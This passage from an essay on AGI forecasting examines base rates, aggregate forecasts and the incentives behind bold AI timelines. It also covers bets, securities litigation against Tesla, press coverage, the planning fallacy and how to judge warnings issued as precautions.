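Under the assumption in the last row, the rule would also have given about 50 percent in each of the past ten years, and the chance of ten failures in a row would have been about one in a thousand. Computing power alone is therefore a poor unit. Years are too, because a year in the 1970s, when there was little money for AI research, counts as much as 2026.

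The rule of succession is most useful as a starting point for someone with no other information. A forecaster who gives a 90 percent chance of AGI next year should be able to explain what raised the figure from a few percent.

### What past failures can and can't show

All 15 expired predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data had failed, which was inevitable because human-level AI did not exist in 2012. Until a first-time event happens, every expired forecast of it has failed, however close the event is. In April 1997, every expired forecast that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match had been wrong, and Deep Blue did so the following month.

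This is the best objection to using base rates against AGI predictions, and it is mostly right. The failures of Simon and his successors show that people who named dates had no reliable way to know them, but not that AGI is far away. The 1.4 percent from the rule of succession is based entirely on AGI not having arrived, so it would be the same if nobody had ever made a prediction.

The failures affect how much the next announcement counts as evidence. An announcement is good evidence only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it's true than when it's false. The starting chance of 1 in 72 is odds of 1 to 71. Suppose a chief executive would certainly say "AGI next year" if it were true, but also says it in half of the other years. Hearing him say it doubles the odds to 2 to 71, a probability of about 2.7 percent. If he says it every year regardless, the odds stay at 1 to 71.

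A test result can be much stronger evidence. If a result were 20 times as likely in the year before AGI as in any other year, it would raise the odds to 20 to 71, a probability of 22 percent. So Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 should change a forecaster's estimate more than Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived, although it is very hard to say by how much.

#### When a trend should outweigh the base rate

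In chess, the trend in results was a better guide than the history of failed predictions. Because programs could play people, everyone could see how far behind the programs were, and by the late 1980s computers were beating strong players. Someone who followed those results would have been right to ignore the failed forecasts of 1957 and 1970. The results directly measured what was being predicted, and further progress mostly required continuing what had already worked.

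Driverless cars met neither condition, because smooth demonstrations revealed almost nothing about rare failures.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. Trends are a good way to predict grind, but human-level AI is harder to classify. If it takes only larger models and more training, extrapolating recent progress makes sense, and the base rate from 1956 is close to irrelevant. If it also takes a new method that lets models keep learning from experience, one of the abilities Hassabis described in April as missing, rising scores on existing tests may be of little use in predicting the date.

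Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight. They wrote that mathematicians rarely predict when someone will solve a major problem, and that the age of this one suggested a solution probably wasn't close. At the start of 2026 the hypothesis had been open for about 166 years, so the rule of succession gave a 1 in 168 chance of a solution that year. Alpöge released the proof in November 2026.

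Anyone watching AI's progress in mathematics had good reason to raise that estimate by October, after OpenAI's announcement about the Navier-Stokes equations. But Tao was still suggesting 2050 that month. The trend pointed in the right direction but didn't provide a date. This example also stands out because the problem was solved, so it shouldn't be treated as typical. For most famous open problems in mathematics, a forecaster who used the base rate at the start of 2026 to predict no solution that year has been right so far.

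### What the combined forecasts say now

Many forecasters combine trends and base rates by judgment, and some organizations publish the average of their forecasts. These averages differ by decades, partly because they concern different events.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed such forecasts in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text, and people directed, checked and revised it. The report describes a large 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The median date for the full automation of labor was 2116.

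The 69-year gap between those two answers is hard to explain, even allowing for slow deployment. If machines did every task better than people, employers would have strong reasons to use them before the next century. The researchers may not have considered the two questions together.

The wording of a question can change forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Zhang and colleagues asked some people for the chance of human-level AI within 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked others how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The second group's estimates were 57 percent shorter, equivalent to about 17 years instead of 40.

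Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has questions about two kinds of AGI. The question about "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a fixed set of tests, including exam questions and an old video game. The question about the "first general AI system" sets harder tests, including a robotics task, assembling a model car. In late July 2026, the site's list of AGI questions showed forecast dates of August 2028 for the easier one and October 2032 for the harder one, each from almost 2,000 forecasters.

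The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher standard when it surveyed its panel in April and May. Its definition requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panelist gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does happen by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

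The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Its February review of AI 2027 forecasts superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that in 2018 Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2070.

| Forecast | Made | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Machines beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
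| Survey described by Sarma and colleagues | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
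| AI Futures Project | February 2026 | Superintelligence, by adjusting the AI 2027 scenario | Mid-2028 to mid-2030 |

Different definitions can't account for all of this disagreement. Superintelligence is a higher standard than either Metaculus question sets, yet the AI Futures Project expects it before Metaculus expects the harder kind of AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training in the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Nobody can settle the matter by checking whose past AGI forecasts were better calibrated, because very few have resolved.

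The groups also differ in who takes part. People join the AI Futures Project, and to some extent Metaculus, because the subject interests them. That may select for people who expect AGI soon, as it may have in the public statements that AI Impacts compared with surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, by contrast, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks.

The institute's 2050 is the median date experts give for AGI if it arrives before 2100, not the year by which they think AGI is more likely than not. An expert who gives an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, and 2050 as the median date if it comes by then, thinks there is only a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and would put the even chance at a later date.

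Comparing these forecasts with the rule of succession shows how much each relies on recent evidence. Given 70 years without success, the rule puts the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at 25 percent (24/95). The institute's 40 percent is moderately higher. For the next six years the rule gives 8 percent (6/77), while Metaculus forecasters put the chance of their harder kind of AGI at about 50 percent over roughly the same period. They could be right, but only if the progress of the past few years is a much better guide than the full 70 years.

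## Why the claims recur after failing

On August 31, 2026, eight months after his deadline for AI smarter than any one human had passed, Elon Musk wrote on X that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complained that this was the old forecast with the date quietly moved back. (The new version leaves out physical work, so it isn't quite the same claim.)

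Musk can keep making these predictions partly because a bold date brings rewards and missing it has few consequences. But people with much less to gain have made similar mistakes, so incentives can't be the whole explanation.

### What a bold date can earn

A company developing a new technology needs money and staff before it has much to sell, and optimistic forecasts help it get them. An engineer choosing between two employers has more reason to join the one that expects to finish in two years than the one that expects to take twenty. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) argues that shared expectations guide researchers' choices, make projects seem legitimate and attract investment. A forecast can have these effects even if it turns out to be wrong.

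Investors hear very large estimates of potential markets, which are even harder to prove wrong than predicted dates. *Portents Of Doom* (DSHR, 2026) describes a forecast by Musk's company SpaceX that its potential market is worth $28.5 trillion, including $22.7 trillion for business uses of AI. The entire American economy produces nearly $32 trillion a year.

Marcus says Musk's errors always run in the direction that raises his share price. The evidence that such claims move prices is mixed. The writer Derek Thompson says a piece of science fiction about AI once moved a trillion dollars. But Roytburg reported that Nvidia's shares fell 2 percent on the next trading day after Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived. They had slipped 0.3 percent after his similar claim in March. Shares in CoreWeave, which depends much more heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 percent in September, but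 probably because of the new model rather than anything Huang said.

Bond markets also give little sign that investors expect AI to speed up growth. Faster growth should push interest rates up, as Halperin argues, but the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point, on average, around major model releases. Executives may still hope to raise their share prices with announcements, but announcements are an unreliable way to do it.

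The reward of attention is better documented. According to The New Yorker, Tetlock found in 2005 that pundits who gave the most interesting interviews tended to get more press coverage, and that being interesting was only weakly connected with being right. His research covered more than 80,000 political predictions. Keohane (2011) describes it more harshly in *That guy who called the big one?*, writing that the experts most in demand were bolder and therefore less accurate.

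### How one lucky forecast makes a reputation

A bold forecast that comes true attracts the most attention, but it can be a sign of poor judgment. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) examined forecasts of variables such as inflation and unemployment that about 50 economists gave the Wall Street Journal between July 2002 and July 2005. The study defined an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast. The economists who were best at predicting extreme outcomes had worse records overall, and the one with the most correct extreme forecasts had "by far, the worst forecasting record".

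Keohane retells the paper's example of Sung Won Sohn, a bank executive who visited a company that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He concluded that there must be money around and raised his forecasts of growth and inflation for 2005. He was right, and he came first in that year's survey after finishing 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous years.

NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* argues that because extreme outcomes are rare, people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while people who overreact to one striking signal predict them often. Suppose 80 careful forecasters and 20 reckless ones each make one forecast a year for ten years. If 1 percent of the careful group's forecasts are extreme and half of those are right, the group makes 4 correct extreme forecasts (80 × 10 × 0.01 × 0.5). If half of the reckless group's forecasts are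 extreme and only a tenth of those are right, the group makes 10 (20 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.1). The reckless group therefore makes 10 of the 14 correct extreme forecasts.

People then trust the wrong forecasters. In a 2013 interview, *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell said that economists whose contrarian forecasts came true once or twice gained a reputation as sages, although they were wrong more often than right.

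This finding applies less well to AI, because it depends on the average forecast being accurate, as it mostly was for inflation in the early 2000s. On AI benchmarks, the average has repeatedly been much too low, as it was for the Olympiad gold medal. When most people are wrong in the same direction, some of those who disagree have good reasons. One correct forecast about AI is still weak evidence of skill, but it shouldn't count against the forecaster.

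### What a missed deadline costs

#### Bets

A bet would give a forecaster something to lose. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over a forecast of AGI by 2029. In April 2024, after Musk predicted AI smarter than any one human, Marcus offered to bet him $1 million. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh quickly proposed raising the bet to $10 million. Marcus offered $1 million again over the August 2026 forecast. He says Musk did not respond to either $1 million offer.

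Musk's silence is only weak evidence that he didn't believe his forecast, even though anyone who thinks an event more likely than not should expect to gain from betting on it at even odds. If his "probably" in 2024 meant 60 percent, his expected gain was $200,000 (0.6 × $1 million − 0.4 × $1 million), a trivial amount for one of the richest people in the world. He would also have had to agree with a hostile critic on what "smarter" meant, and Marcus would have received most of the publicity. But his silence does show that he could keep making such forecasts without putting money behind them.

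Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, bet Gary Marcus at the end of 2024 that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If he is wrong, he gives $20,000. Those odds favor Brundage only if AI's chance of success is above about 91 percent (20,000 ÷ 22,000), so the stakes are a much more precise measure of his confidence than a word like "probably".

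On September 2, 2026, Marcus said AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks in his bet with Brundage. One of them is to master a new video game within hours. The next day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so Marcus's count may already be out of date. Even if the video game task counts as solved, Brundage needs seven more, and the list includes an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

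Some skeptics offer bets so that people will take their skepticism seriously. The writer Freddie deBoer says in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* that this is the only way. He also tells people there to "prove, don't predict", although offering a wager means making a prediction.

Tournaments can hold many more people to account by scoring everyone on the same questions. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) describes one in which the winning team's best method was on the right side of 50 percent in 86.2 percent of its daily forecasts. Executives who already get headlines for unscored predictions have little reason to enter.

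#### The law

American law makes it hard for investors to win damages over a missed deadline. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act has a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements. According to the law firm Proskauer, it covers statements that come with meaningful warnings, and statements by someone who doesn't know they are false or misleading. Without protection like this, companies would have good reason to say nothing about their plans.

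Tesla has relied on this protection more than once. Investors sued over optimistic statements that the company and Musk made in 2017 about its ability to build 5,000 cars a week. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected their case in January 2021. It held that the law can protect a stated goal even if the goal includes assumptions about present facts, as long as the company gives meaningful warnings, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*. Factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the court said this alone didn't show that he meant to deceive anyone.

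In February 2023, investors brought a similar case over statements about self-driving that Musk, Tesla and others had made since 2019. A federal judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed it in September 2024. She found that most of the statements were forward-looking, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk and Tesla made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024).

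Tesla's lawyers had called some of the deadlines "puffery", the legal term for boasts that no reasonable investor would rely on. The judge agreed about phrases such as "aspirationally by the end of the year". After Musk wrote that "justice prevails", Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* replied that he had won because a judge thought reasonable investors wouldn't believe him. This is a little unfair, since puffery was only one of several grounds for the ruling.

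On appeal, the investors argued that Musk had a clear motive because he needed a higher Tesla share price to buy Twitter (Eslinger, *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told*, 2025). They lost again on December 2, 2025, in the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), a ruling that doesn't set a precedent. The judges treated some of the statements about dates as opinions. The investors had also cited letters between Tesla and California regulators, but the judges answered that Tesla never told the regulators the timeline was impossible, and had confirmed that Musk was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement" (*Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*). By January 2026, the panel had refused to rehear the case (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving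 Technology*, 2026).

Both courts found only that the investors hadn't alleged enough to show that Musk disbelieved his dates, not that he believed them. The rulings also don't settle claims by customers. When the judge dismissed the investors' case in 2024, Tesla owners were pursuing a separate case over the company's marketing, and federal prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*.

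The law gives executives a reason to hedge, since a forecast qualified with "aspirationally" is easier to defend in court than a flat promise. It probably makes forecasts vaguer but no less common. It can't explain predictions by researchers who have no shareholders.

#### The press

Marcus blames reporters as well as Musk. On the morning he wrote his September post, The Information had reported Musk's latest forecasts of a billion humanoid robots and a fivefold gain in productivity. Marcus says the publication explained why Musk wanted to build the robots but didn't evaluate the forecasts or look at his record. Marcus asked an expert, Rodney Brooks, who called the robot forecast a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot now in use is anywhere near 1 percent as productive as a person.

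News coverage favors forecasters because a prediction is news when someone makes it, but nothing visible happens when its deadline passes. In January 2026 Musk predicted at Davos that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of the year. Mint's *Quote of the Day* compared his words to a grenade and wrote that the declaration "collapses that timeline dramatically", although a prediction doesn't change when AI will reach that level.

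Many reporters do challenge forecasters or check their records. Marcus credits Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist with challenging Musk, and Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker with challenging Altman. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Worst Predictions and Broken Promises* collected Musk's failures and mentioned Marcus's bet. Morris pointed to Musk's past record when he reported the April 2024 forecast.

Marcus may still be right that such stories are exceptions, but he gives examples rather than a count. deBoer goes further and says the opinions that reach mass audiences are overwhelmingly credulous about AI, based on his own reading. Someone could test both claims by counting how many of a few hundred news stories about AI deadlines mention the speaker's earlier deadlines.

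Outsiders sometimes do the checking instead. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu examined the most widely cited AI skeptic he had come across. In 2022, he had reviewed the predictions of futurists, including Kurzweil, and found that both the results and the reasoning were generally wrong, though Kurzweil's reputation doesn't seem to have suffered much.

### Mistakes that honest forecasters repeat

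People underestimate how long projects will take even when they have no investors to impress. Students at Waterloo, for example, finished their theses later than they had predicted. Psychologists call this mistake the planning fallacy. People estimate how long a project will take by imagining the steps to finishing it, and they treat earlier delays as bad luck that won't recur.

In another of Buehler and colleagues' experiments, students who only recalled earlier deadlines were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only when students also had to work out how the current task might go the way earlier tasks had. Musk's record fits this. In July 2023 he admitted that his earlier self-driving forecasts had been wrong, then gave another date and missed it.

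The planning fallacy applies to people's own projects. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to predict when someone else would finish a task, the predictions tended to be too late. The fallacy is therefore a good explanation of Musk's deadlines for Tesla, but not of Hinton's deadline, which was for software that other people would build for hospitals he didn't run.

Extrapolation can mislead people about any project. Suppose a self-driving car fails once every 1,000 miles and has to reach one failure every 500,000, which takes about nine doublings. If the distance between failures doubles every six months, the job will take four and a half years. An engineer who measures progress during a good spell, when the distance doubles in two months, will sincerely promise the car in 18 months. After 18 months he will have completed three doublings and have six to go, and if he makes the same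 mistake again, he will just as sincerely say the car is a year away.

Another problem with Musk's April 2024 forecast of AI smarter than any one human is that nobody knows how much hardware it takes to match a person. He said computing hardware for AI was growing tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months, and that the curve "looks insane". Over the 20 months to his deadline, tenfold growth every year would multiply the hardware by 46, and tenfold growth every nine months would multiply it by 167, but neither number helps set a date without knowledge of how much is needed.

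Estimates of how much work remains have a similar weakness. In spring 2026 OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and expected it within a couple of years, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He may well be right, but the percentage supports the date only if the last quarter is about as easy as the rest, and for driverless cars the last part was much harder.

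#### Explaining away a miss

Experts who are wrong rarely conclude that they misunderstood the subject. Tetlock asked experts about their failed forecasts in research for his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Some said they had been almost right, or that only the timing was off. Others blamed an event nobody could have foreseen, or said they had made "the right mistake" because an error in the other direction would have been worse. Most changed their minds less than their own earlier answers implied they should.

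Hinton defended his prediction in 2025 by saying he had been wrong about when AI would read scans but not about the direction. This defense is sometimes correct. Driverless taxis now exist, and people who dismissed them altogether were further off than people who expected them in 2020. But the defense doesn't work for a forecast that was mainly about the date, and it lets the forecaster avoid asking why the date was wrong.

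### Whether self-interest explains the pattern

Self-interest is probably not the main cause, because people with little to sell have set equally bold deadlines. Hinton worked part time for Google in 2016, but he was a university researcher with no radiology product to promote, and his deadline was as bold as an executive's. His own explanation, that he didn't know what radiologists do, is more convincing than a financial motive. Simon and Newell weren't selling chess computers in 1957 either. Academics do compete for grants and attention, but these three had far less at stake than Musk does.

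Jacob Coxon's warning is also hard to explain by self-interest. He quit Anthropic in September 2026 and claims that AI could kill everyone by 2030 (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he apparently gave up money. He gained a lot of attention, but it's hard to believe he did it for that alone.

Other people have lengthened their timelines when a short one would have been better publicity. Lifland and Kokotajlo did so when they graded AI 2027, and they preferred the averages that made their scenario look less accurate. But Hassabis moved his date for AGI closer in 2026. AI was improving quickly and his company stood to benefit from a shorter timeline, so we can't tell from his case which mattered more.

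Self-interest probably produces short predictions mainly by influencing who runs AI companies, rather than by making people lie. Someone who thinks AGI is two years away is more likely to start an AI company than someone who thinks it is fifty years away, and investors are more likely to fund her. So reporters who interview the heads of AI companies will hear a lot of short timelines, and most of the speakers may be sincere.

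The title of Marcus (2024), *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, warrants caution, because manipulation usually implies that the speaker knows better. A long run of errors in a profitable direction makes that more likely, but sincere optimists would make the same errors. Marcus has an interest in the argument too, since he is known mainly as a skeptic and the piece is an extract from a book.

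### When a warning is a precaution

People who name short dates have a reasonable defense. AI has improved very fast, and people who expected rapid progress have often predicted benchmark results more accurately than cautious experts, so a trend can justify a short date. A warning can also be worth giving even when the date is unlikely, because preparing too early may do much less harm than preparing too late.

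Suppose a government could spend $1 billion now on preparing for AGI, and this would prevent $50 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2029. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of AGI by then is above 2 percent. An adviser who puts the chance at 10 percent is right to recommend the spending, even though AGI probably won't arrive by then and she will look like an alarmist. It would be a mistake to count her warning as a failed forecast, because she thought AGI by 2029 was unlikely.

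Hassabis's July 2026 essay is a warning of this kind. He wrote that AGI could arrive within a few years, but also that "nobody in the world knows for sure" what will happen, according to Nairametrics' *DeepMind CEO warns AGI could arrive within few years, urges global safeguards* (2026). He proposed an American standards body that would get access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Smaller developers' less advanced models would be exempt, according to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*. If AGI doesn't arrive until 2045, the main downside of the proposal will be some testing and some late product launches. The tests would also cover the cybersecurity risks that current models pose.

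Hassabis has been unusually open about choosing urgent words to move governments and the public. In May he closed his presentation at Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", and he then called some of his terms "a little bit provocative", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He was describing his terms, not his date, which was still around 2030. In Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*, he said he had also wanted to be "authentic" about what he thought, so the words could be both sincere and chosen for effect. Listeners should probably ignore the tone and ask for the evidence behind his date.

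A warning should be graded as a forecast when its advice makes sense only if the date is roughly right. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists fits this description, because a hospital that followed it would have been short of doctors for years if the date was wrong. Musk's 2019 promise to Tesla owners does too, since someone who bought a car expecting robotaxi income in 2020 didn't get any. It's fairer to grade a warning as a precaution when the action it recommends takes little money or effort, is reversible, and is sensible even at a low probability.

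By this standard, Coxon's warning is difficult to treat as a precaution. Forlini objects that Coxon doesn't say what people are supposed to do about it. Without a recommended action, nobody can compare the consequences of acting with those of waiting.

The speaker also has to make the precautionary case before the deadline. Someone who says "next year for sure" and later argues that it was better to be early is using Tetlock's "right mistake" defense.

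False alarms make the next warning less persuasive, even when the recommended action is cheap. Hassabis complained to Axios that his economist friends still weren't taking AGI seriously enough, and decades of missed dates may be one reason. He could make a stronger case by giving a probability for each year instead of a date, which would also help governments decide how much to spend on preparation.
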